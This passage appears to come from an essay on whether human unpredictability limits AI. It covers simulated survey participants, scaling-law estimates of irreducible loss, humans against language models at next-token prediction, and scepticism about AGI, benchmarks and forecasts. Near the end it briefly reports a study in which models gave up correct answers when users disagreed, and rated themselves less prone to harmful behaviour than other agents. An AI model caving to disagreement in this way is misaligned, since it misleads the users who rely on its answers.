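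Without a noise ceiling, it isn't clear how good 50.4% is. Many of the questions offered a scale of answers, and a model that predicted "agree" when the person said "strongly agree" was marked wrong. If people repeated only 60% of their answers when asked again, Chiron's normalised score would be 84%, but if they repeated 90%, it would be 56%. The test also used answers that people had already given, so it shows how well one part of a person's record predicts another, but not how well Chiron would predict that person's answers several years later.

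### Too little variety

Simulated people also tend to resemble one another too much. When the three leading models estimated Reddit users' personality traits from their posts, the estimates varied only about 40% as much as the users' self-ratings. Chiron's estimates varied 57% as much.

A narrow range of estimates can be correct when a model predicts individuals. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with people's true scores, their squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is 40% of the scores' standard deviation. The model should stay close to the average when it has little information about someone, just as the best prediction for the tea drinker is "tea" every morning. But a simulated population should vary as much as the real one, and one built from these estimates would vary too little.

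The missing variety can seriously distort the results of simulated experiments. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation within the groups. If the averages differ by 0.2 points and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1, the effect is 0.2. Simulated people with the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.25 would produce an effect of 0.8.

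Ye and colleagues tested for this with 15 published studies kept out of the training data. The leading models' estimates of effect size were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, while those of the language model from which they built Chiron were off by 0.80. The researchers attribute the difference to companies training chatbots to give answers people approve of, which favours typical responses over unusual ones.

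Chiron was trained on invented participants whose answers matched the averages and spreads in 63 other studies. Its average error was 0.22, and it predicted the direction of 90.5% of the effects. It detected only 20 of the effects that were statistically significant in the human data, compared with 29 to 31 for the leading models, but it gave far fewer false alarms. These results suggest that much of the models' lack of variety comes from how developers train them, and that better training can restore some of that variety.

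### How much of the gap is chance

As with lifespans, a group's average is much easier to predict than the outcome for any one member. If children's grades typically differ from the average by 0.7 points, the average for a random group of 1,000 will typically be within about 0.02 points of the overall average. But the overall average may change over time, and the Fragile Families contestants never had to predict outcomes for children born in a later year.

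Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions about individuals when the outcome is only a day away, or when an earlier measurement of it is a good guide to its later value. They think most outcomes that interest policymakers and scientists fit neither description. So far, models have predicted single events several years ahead poorly, as the sceptic would expect. This doesn't show that the events are random, because the models also lacked information that someone could have collected.

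Sivak and colleagues tried to measure part of the role of chance in births. They simulated people whose chances of having a child depended only on their age, whether they had a partner and whether they wanted a child within three years. Everyone kept to their plans. Chance determined in which month a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy led to a birth and whether contraception failed. A model that knew all three facts about each person could be wrong only because of chance.

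That model's F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for a population like the survey's, and between 0.88 and 0.96 for one like the registers'. The lower figures assume that contraceptive failure causes 17% of births, and the higher ones assume 1%. The best real models scored 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the registers, so this kind of chance explains only part of their errors.

Sivak and colleagues warn that their estimate could be too high or too low. Some of what they treated as chance, such as differences in fertility between women of the same age, might be predictable from genetic or medical data. But they left out the accidents that determine whether people meet a partner, lose a job or change their minds about having children. They say this kind of chance is harder to quantify, and reproductive medicine has no figures for it.

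## What scaling laws say about randomness in human text

Writing is human behaviour too, and people have left a much larger record of it than of births or school grades. At almost every point in a text, the writer could have chosen another word. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so researchers can score it by the probabilities it gave to the words people wrote. The average surprisal computed from those probabilities is an upper limit on the entropy of the text.

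### Shannon's guessing game

Before there were language models, Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, tested how well a person could predict text. A participant guessed each letter of a passage in turn until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.8 bits. But when the participant knew the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

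A record of guesses gives only a range for the entropy, because different levels of entropy can produce the same record. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. Every letter might be an 80–20 choice, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or 60% of the letters might be certain and the other 40% an even choice between two, which averages 0.4 bits per letter. With 100 letters of context, Shannon's range for English was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

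He warned that his samples were small and that the lower figure applied only to a perfect guesser. He also expected the entropy to fall further if the guesser could use the structure of whole paragraphs and chapters. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, refined the method by having people bet on the next letter at 27-for-1 odds. A bet shows which letter someone favours and how confident she is. The faster her money grows, the lower the estimated entropy.

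### The 2022 scaling law

Language models predict tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

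with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

- L is the loss, which is the model's average surprise (its cross-entropy) in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The term A/N^0.34 is the loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text. The term B/D^0.28 is the loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps.
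- A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents set how quickly they shrink.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and text.

The researchers used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

$$1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94 \text{ nats}$$

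so E accounts for 87% of the loss. A loss of 1.94 nats means that the model typically gives the token a person wrote a probability of 14%. A model with no error of its own would reach only 18%. At roughly four characters per token, E is about 0.6 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range.

Halving the size term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Adding parameters or text does not change E.

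A much simpler case shows why such a formula has a constant in it. Suppose an observer estimates how often each of k outcomes occurs by counting D examples. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) derives the expected loss, which is approximately

$$H + \frac{k-1}{2D} \text{ nats}$$

where H is the entropy. After watching the tea drinker for 100 mornings, an observer would lose about 0.005 nats through errors in the estimate. After 10,000 mornings the loss would be a hundred times smaller, but her own variability would still be there.

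### What the constant measures

Hoffmann and colleagues say that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". They estimated it at 1.69 by extending a curve far beyond the models they had trained, and never observed a loss that low. The estimate is also specific to one collection of text, mostly web pages, books and news, and to the way they split it into tokens.

E also doesn't measure how random people's minds are. Like a noise ceiling, it depends on what the observer knows, which here is only the preceding text. Some of the surprise comes from the events writers describe, such as the score of a football match in a news report.

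In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They estimated E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, as one of their lead authors confirmed. They had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a training set of 100 billion tokens.

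*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimates E at about 1.87 from a fit to C4, a different collection of web text. The table applies all three formulas to a model with the same size and amount of training text as Chinchilla.

| Fit | E | Size term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| C4 web text, 2023 | 1.87 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.02 |
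| Re-estimate, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The 2024 re-estimate hardly changes the total loss, but it puts the part that better models could remove at 0.16 nats instead of 0.25. Researchers can measure the total directly, but their estimate of the irreducible part depends on how they fit the scaling law.

### Whether there is a fixed floor

Later work gives more reason to treat E cautiously. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the 2022 formula predicts poorly for models trained with much more computing power than those used to fit it, and that its predictions get worse as the gap grows. Estimating E requires the most extreme extrapolation, to a model of infinite size.

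The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) finds a substantial floor when it fits the 2022 formula to models trained on computer code, but a floor close to zero when it uses a newer formula called Farseer. The paper suggests that the true floor might be very low because a long enough passage usually appears only once in the data, with only one continuation. That is weak evidence about people, though, because a passage with one recorded continuation could still have continued differently.

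The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the average surprise of four models as that text grew longer. On web pages it was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Only poetry seemed to reach a plateau. With longer contexts, the models predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty. The results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, but the decline could stop at lengths beyond those the researchers tested.

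*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the irreducible loss into a part that more context could remove and a "subjective" part that would remain. Increasing model size (N) and training data (D) reduces neither part. For example, if a user asks for a birthday message without saying whom it is for, a larger model can't work out the name, but the user can supply it. Even then, she may have no settled preference between two good messages.

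In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) define the irreducible loss as the true entropy of the next token given the context. They treat its value as uncertain, assuming 0.317 nats per byte and repeating their calculations for values from 0.260 to 0.334. A byte is one character in plain English text, so the range is about 0.38 to 0.48 bits per character. This range is below Shannon's lower figure, but he gave his participant only 100 letters of context and used different text.

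They also show that some of the loss is reducible, without needing to know how much is irreducible. Two models with the same design, trained from different random starting points, give somewhat different predictions, and combining the predictions lowers the loss. Since nothing can lower the irreducible part, the improvement must come from reducing the models' own errors. The improvement is only a minimum for those errors, because combining predictions doesn't remove mistakes that both models make.

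The uncertainty about E doesn't help the sceptic much. If E is high, existing models already predict text almost as well as any model could, and if it is low, people's writing is less random than it seemed. The sceptic could still argue that the remaining structure is too complex to learn, but that argument doesn't depend on randomness.

### How a model handles the randomness

Suppose a text begins "On Saturday we went to the". The next word could be "beach", "cinema" or many others. The writer's freedom to choose raises the model's loss, but the model can still learn which words are likely.

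A model is calibrated if its probabilities are right on average, so that, for example, the tokens to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be correct 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of 45 publicly available models to improve their calibration, and the loss fell by less than 0.34%, so the models needed very little correction. Calibration alone is a low standard, because a model that ignored the context and always gave each word its overall frequency in English would also be calibrated. The models' low loss shows that they use the context as well.

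Abilities can depend on a small part of the loss. Suppose that one token in every hundred is the answer to a problem, and that a weak model typically gives the right answer a 10% probability while a strong one gives it 90%. If they do equally well on everything else, their average losses differ by only

$$\frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 0.022 \text{ nats}$$

or about 1% of Chinchilla's loss. Someone who looked only at the loss would hardly notice the difference, but someone who wanted the answers certainly would.

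For example, Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that had four times as many parameters but about a quarter as much training text. Both took the same amount of computing to train. By the 2022 formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 0.05 nats lower, yet it answered 67.6% of a set of exam questions correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The gain came from the part of the loss that more data could reduce, so it didn't require overcoming the randomness in human text.

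### People against models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models at guessing the next token in passages from the web. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses, seeing the right answer after each one. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant, though people might be expected to predict language better than a small model if they understand it better. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

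Tokens are an unnatural unit for people, which explains some of the gap. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably, but they couldn't tell how much of this came from removing awkward tokens and how much from removing rare names.

Guessing the most likely token also doesn't show how confident people are. In a second experiment, the researchers showed 54 people two candidate tokens, one from the original text and one from a language model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the answers to estimate people's average surprise, which was higher than that of the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. This estimate is rougher because people could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally poor at giving calibrated probabilities.

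Yet people wrote much more coherently than GPT-2, so a person can be good at producing text while being poor at predicting it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Knowing many facts that have nothing to do with writing well also helps a predictor.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

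The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text may take more intelligence than writing it did. He is responding to people who assume that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the text's writers.

One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person who writes "8,051, 83, 97" can start with 83 and 97 and multiply them. A model that has read only "8,051" has to factor it to predict the rest. This is easy for small numbers, but nobody knows a practical method for very large ones. The results section of a scientific paper reports what researchers saw happen in an experiment, but a model has to work out the result from the earlier sections. An author may also have spent days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time.

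The prime numbers also show a problem with interpreting E. Once the product is known, the factors are fixed, so their true entropy is zero (apart from their order). But if no model can learn to find them, the loss on them will look irreducible in a formula fitted to models' losses. Fitted values of E may therefore include loss from text that is difficult to work out as well as from text that is random.

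Yudkowsky also wrote that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human". Several readers objected that being human has no fixed level of difficulty and that people also face tasks they never master. In the discussion, he endorsed a more modest reading, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That is enough to answer the claim that human text limits models to human ability. It doesn't show that any model will pass the human level, since a task can reward an ability that a model never acquires. One reviewer added that the question had become less relevant by 2024, because companies no longer trained their models only to predict human text.

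### Low loss is not the same as intelligence

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) objects to the comparison with people because a model might reach a low loss mainly by knowing a lot. Models store more general knowledge than anyone can remember, which may explain their advantage, and they could predict the next token well but still plan poorly. The arithmetic for rare answers supports the objection, since a model could also lower its average loss by 0.022 nats by learning more names and stock phrases. The loss alone therefore can't show which abilities a model has, so researchers have to test those directly.

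A model that predicts text well may not generate it as well. Centaur, for example, predicted other players' choices well but failed to change machines when it played the game itself. A language model writing a long answer has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes.

### Less variety than people

Ye and colleagues blamed the lack of variety in simulated survey participants on the further training that companies give chatbots. Prose shows signs of a similar narrowing.

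*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the entropy of long passages written by GPT-5 at 0.74 bits per character, compared with 0.77 for English prose from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. The method reduces each text to 27 symbols, as Shannon did, and counts what follows each recurring string, so the result doesn't depend on another language model's predictions. The gap is only about 4%, and differences in subject or period could also have caused it. The paper says this isn't a full comparison of models.

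In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) had language models divide texts into a few meaningful parts, divide those parts again, and continue down to single tokens. They then found the maximum number of parts per division that best fitted each collection of texts. In their theory, a larger number means less predictable text. The best fit was two for children's stories written by AI, three for children's stories written by people, four for adult fiction and six for modern poetry. But the two collections of children's stories may differ in other ways, such as the age of their intended readers.

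Both studies measure variety within individual texts. A chatbot could write stories that are each as unpredictable as a person's and still tell nearly the same story to everyone who asks. To measure this repetition, researchers would have to compare many answers to the same request.

The narrowing isn't evidence that human variety is too random to model if further training causes it. The same model may have matched that variety more closely before a company trained it to prefer typical answers. The loss of variety matters little to someone who needs one correct translation or a working program.

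## Whether human-level ability requires a model of a human

There are at least three ways engineers could build a machine that translates text or writes programs. They could copy a brain, train a program to imitate what people write and do, or train a program to succeed at the task by whatever method works. Landgrebe and Smith's premise that AGI requires an emulation of the human brain rules out the second and third.

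### Copying a brain

Heninger and Johnson explain why chaos could make it hard to limit the detail a copy of a brain needs to behave like the original. A modeller would like to replace each neuron with a few equations. If the neuron is itself chaotic, the equations may not behave enough like it, and the modeller may have to model its proteins instead. If the proteins amplify still smaller disturbances, the model may have to include atoms. They treat emulation as an upper limit on how hard AGI could be to build, since there may be an easier way.

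Some people defend emulation with the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. That would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is only a conjecture, and that a simulation would need equations and a starting state for roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can obtain. This is a good objection to copying a brain atom by atom.

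Another objection is that even an exact simulation of a brain couldn't predict an open environment, because it would follow only one of the brain's possible histories. But a living person has the same limitation and still counts as intelligent.

They also argue that intelligence needs the whole brain, because drugs and diseases that disturb only part of it do harm. This shows that a brain depends on its parts, but other designs may not need them, just as a diesel engine doesn't need the spark plugs that a petrol engine does.

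### Imitating people

Companies first train a language model to imitate human text. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accept that machines can partially emulate the mind, and compare these emulations to weather forecasts. But they deny that such emulations could ever amount to general intelligence.

A program that learns from examples can be expected to do well on new cases if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the program will always meet cases from outside that distribution, and good scores in training don't guarantee that it will do well on them.

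Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a repeated bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all possible results grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss turn $100 into $90. The odds never change, so someone who watched enough rounds could learn them and work out both figures. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't make a process unlearnable, though Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are not this simple. Learning becomes unreliable when the odds change in ways that can't be predicted from past results.

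A weaker form of the objection still holds: human circumstances change, and nobody can guarantee that a program trained on past data will cope with new situations. People have no such guarantee either, but they cope when a new situation has enough in common with old ones. Researchers can test how well programs cope by giving them new problems.

### Training for success

The first version of AlphaGo was trained on human games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with only the rules of Go and at first played almost at random. DeepMind's training method repeatedly adjusted its neural network to better match the moves that a search had found best and to better predict who would win. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

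DeepMind also trained a similar network on the games of human experts. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was much better at Go and surpassed human players.

Barry Smith accepts that machines can win in confined settings with fixed rules. But in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), he denies that machine learning can discover the rules of every activity in an open environment. He thinks human brains discover such rules every day.

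Go is an easy case for this kind of training. A computer can play millions of games and always tell who won, whereas nobody can learn nursing by making millions of mistakes with patients. Developers of language models get around part of this problem by first training a model to imitate text, then rewarding it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Training by reward is harder for work where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one.

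An unpredictable environment is less of an obstacle, because a machine can often react instead of predicting. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre would become about 39 centimetres after eight hits. A good player traps the ball on a flipper when she can, which removes most of the uncertainty, and then aims again instead of trying to plan eight hits ahead.

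### Whether the brain's randomness does useful work

Heninger and Johnson think it plausible that people can do some things only because chaos in the brain amplifies uncertainty from the atomic scale. If so, a machine without that chaos might be unable to do those things.

Randomness can be useful. Someone who always plays the slot machine with the best record so far may never learn that another machine is better if it lost the first time she tried it. Choosing a machine at random one time in ten would eventually correct her mistake.

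It also helps against an opponent. Suppose a footballer scores 60% of her penalties when the goalkeeper dives to the correct side and 90% when he dives the wrong way. If she shoots left with probability q and the goalkeeper knows her habits, he will dive to her more likely side, and she will score with probability

$$0.9 - 0.3 \times \max(q,\,1-q)$$

Always shooting left gives her 60%, and shooting left four times in five gives her 66%. Her best strategy is to choose each side half the time, unpredictably, which gives her 75%.

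A third use is escaping from poor solutions. A program looking for the best delivery route might make small changes and keep only those that shorten the route. It can then get stuck on a route that no small change improves, even though a very different one is shorter. A method called simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that makes things worse by an amount Δ, with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

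T is a setting called the temperature. When Δ is 1, the program accepts the change 37% of the time at a temperature of 1, but less than once in 20,000 tries at a temperature of 0.1. The program starts at a high temperature so that it can leave bad routes, then lowers the temperature as it settles on a good one.

Computers already use randomness in all these ways, and they rarely need true chance. They usually get random numbers from a deterministic program whose output passes statistical tests for randomness. A poker program can use such a number to decide whether to bluff. If the players who lost to Shannon's guessing machine are typical, the program will have fewer habits for an opponent to exploit than most people do.

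A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that a random number generator could replace anything useful that chaos contributes. Brains have enabled people to travel to the moon, which is far too unlikely to have happened by accident, so brains must have ways of learning that reliably pick up regularities in the world. The reader argued that chaos can't be the source of that reliability because it has no predictable benefits beyond those of random numbers.

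The argument holds for the unpredictable part of chaos, but a chaotic system also has structure. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied smell in rabbits, proposed that the brain stores each odour it has learned as a distinct pattern of activity, and that the chaos between sniffs lets it switch quickly to any of these patterns. If he was right, replacing the activity with random numbers would erase the rabbit's memories.

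A program's equations could still produce the same set of patterns. Its activity would soon diverge from any particular rabbit's, but this wouldn't matter if it settled into the right pattern when the program detected the odour. Freeman's proposal therefore gives engineers a reason to study the structure of the brain's dynamics, but not to reproduce the exact course of its activity.

Someone who thinks chaos is an obstacle might have a stronger argument about speed. A large enough quantum computer could factor numbers that an ordinary computer would take far too long to factor, and perhaps neurons can similarly do some useful calculation much faster than chips can. But nobody has identified such a calculation that human thought depends on.

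### Machines are variable too

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the variation that comes from the choice of questions. If A is the model's score on a question x, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(E[A \mid x]\big) + E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid x)\big]$$

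The variance between questions is large when some questions are much harder than others, and the variance within questions is large when the model's answers to the same question vary. A model that always solves one half of the questions and never solves the other half scores 50%, and all of its variance is between questions. A model with an even chance on every question also scores 50% on average, but all of its variance is within questions.

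When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, variation in each model's answers from one attempt to the next usually affected the results more than the choice of questions did. Researchers can average out this variation by asking a model each question many times, but this is harder with people because they remember their earlier answers.

When two models each solve about half of 164 programming problems, a standard calculation requires a gap of 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many attempts reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

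Models also predict their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models how they would behave in nine kinds of test and compared the answers with their behaviour. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, in each of several academic subjects. The correlation between prediction and behaviour averaged 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. The average behaviour of other models was a better predictor than either, at 0.53.

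Noise in the models' behaviour doesn't fully explain their failures. Even with the exact questions, they typically reached only about a quarter of the highest correlation possible given the noise. They also predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

So a program can answer difficult questions without having a good model of itself, let alone of a person. Developers can build such a program without being able to predict what it will do, as with Turing's number program. They learn much of what it does from tests, which cover only a few of the situations that users will put it in.

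### What sceptics said machines would never do

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality. They thought machine learning, despite its success in translation, could not be extended to such dialogue. According to Rapaport, their later book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so their case against AGI depends heavily on this claim. They also claim, according to the University at Buffalo, that nobody could engineer a machine to rival a crow's cognitive performance.

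In 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a human-like persona, to be the human 73% of the time. This doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith, because five minutes with a stranger covers only a small part of human conversation, and a program can seem human while understanding little.

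It is harder to test whether a machine can match a crow. A crow has to find food in unfamiliar places and judge which animals are dangerous, all while controlling its body. A program's scores in conversation or mathematics are no evidence that a robot could do the same. Landgrebe and Smith's example of looking after children in a playground raises the same problem, because a carer has to notice a fall and reach the child in time. Their prediction is much more likely to hold for physical work like this than for anything a person does at a keyboard.

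### How far to trust the scores

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores on standard tests are poor evidence of general ability. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which the best models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on the test. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

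A model's score is too high if it remembers solutions and too low if the tests reject correct work. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84%.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are less likely to have seen. Leading models solved about 23% of its problems when it appeared in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the problems are also longer and harder, so the lack of familiar solutions can explain only part of the drop. By December 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 55.6% for GPT-5.2, although this was on the public part of the test.

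Developers can also improve a score by choosing what to publish. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith cite research showing that some companies privately tried many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, each on a different set of questions, and chance typically moves a score by 4 points, the highest score will be about 7.5 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith connect such practices to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

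A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect whether a model was trained on a test's questions. This is a serious problem for old tests, but researchers can avoid it by using new problems. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It worked within the contestants' time limit, and the competition's graders marked its answers.

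In May 2025 DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that found a mathematical method it can't have copied from its training data, because nobody had found it before. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the changes that score best. Its method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best known method that could also be extended to larger matrices had needed 49.

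Landgrebe and Smith can answer that mathematics has fixed rules, so these successes fall within Smith's exception for confined settings. That is a reasonable reading of what he said, but the exception now has to cover much more than board games, including problems that only a few people can solve.

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger argument about reliability. A program that completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and doesn't detect its mistakes, will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often catch them before the end. Landgrebe and Smith say that language models write code with high error rates and often without regard to the design of the larger system, and they blame such code for outages at Amazon in March 2026. They also say that language models are very effective in software engineering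 if people carefully review their output. That strongly recommends the models as programming aids, but the need for review is a good reason to doubt that they can replace programmers.

### Results that would count against each side

A single AGI would prove Landgrebe and Smith wrong, but partial successes are harder to interpret. A program that handled a company's complaints for a year without supervision, at least as well as its staff, would be strong evidence against their view of conversation. A robot that could safely look after children in an ordinary playground would also be strong evidence against their position. But Landgrebe and Smith could dismiss either result by calling the task narrow afterwards, so they would need to say beforehand which tasks they consider open.

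Critics of the premise that AGI requires emulation should expect machines to keep most of their ability when researchers replace old problems with new ones of the same difficulty, and to become more reliable at long tasks as training improves. If scores repeatedly collapsed on new problems, and larger models and better training didn't help, the critics would have to admit that the machines had mostly learned the tests. If engineers then made progress only by copying more of the brain's workings, the premise would look much more plausible, but it still wouldn't be proven, because someone might find another method.

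## What human unpredictability implies for forecasts of machine intelligence

Forecasts about machine intelligence concern whether machines will ever match people, when they will, and how far beyond people they could go. Human unpredictability affects each of these forecasts differently, and an argument that is very important to one can be irrelevant to another.

### Whether it arrives at all

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts conducted in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens,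 the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The chance of AGI by a given year is

$$P(\text{by } t) = P(\text{ever}) \times P(\text{by } t \mid \text{ever})$$

This gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for 2050, if we treat "ever" as "before 2100". Suppose a reader accepts these figures and then finds a new proof that AGI is impossible, which she thinks has a 10% chance of being sound. AGI never arrives if the proof is sound, and her earlier figures stand if it isn't, so she multiplies each of them by 0.9.

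| AGI by | Before the proof | After the proof | Share of the total, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 18% | 25% |
| 2050 | 40% | 36% | 50% |
| 2065 | 60% | 54% | 75% |
| 2100 | 80% | 72% | 100% |

The proof lowers her overall probability of AGI, but her median date, assuming AGI arrives, is still 2050. Even if she gave the proof a 50% chance of being sound, she would still put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 20%.

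But the proof has to be new to her. The experts already gave a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, and some of them presumably had arguments like Landgrebe and Smith's in mind. If she took off another 10% for those arguments, she would be counting them twice. An argument that no robot could look after children in a playground wouldn't lower this forecast, because the definition leaves out physical work.

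Multiplying the two medians is also only approximate, because they may come from different experts. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 90%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two estimates gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 18%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%.

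An argument against one route to AGI can change a forecast of when AGI will arrive, as well as whether it will. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that people who believe in AGI mainly because a computer could emulate a brain should become less confident if chaos makes emulation harder. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so her median date, given that it arrives, is 2050. Suppose also that 10 points of the 80% come from scenarios where emulation succeeds after 2070 and nothing else works. If she decides that emulation is impossible, her total falls to 70%, but her chance for 2050 stays at 40%. That is now 57% of the total, so her median moves to before 2050. It moves because she has ruled out some late scenarios, even though she has no new reason to expect AGI sooner.

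### Dating AGI from the brain

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the complexity of the brain would hold AI back. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far exceed human intelligence by about 2045. They said faster computers wouldn't be enough, because programmers would first need a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. They expected this understanding to come more slowly as scientists learned more, an effect they called the complexity brake, because each discovery about a natural system tends to reveal further detail that needs its own specialists and theories.

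Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complex as his critics feared, because it has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated it would compress to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concern the brain. People also learn much from experience, but he pointed out that machines can learn too.

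His figure is an upper limit on how long a description of the newborn brain's design has to be, given a cell that can read it. It doesn't show how hard the design is to work out, since even a cipher with a short description can be impractical to break.

Developers have since built language models without the theory of thought that Allen and Greaves considered necessary, and without the study of the brain's design that Kurzweil expected to guide them. So the complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it hasn't slowed AI in the way Allen and Greaves predicted. Their doubt about 2045 could still prove right for other reasons.

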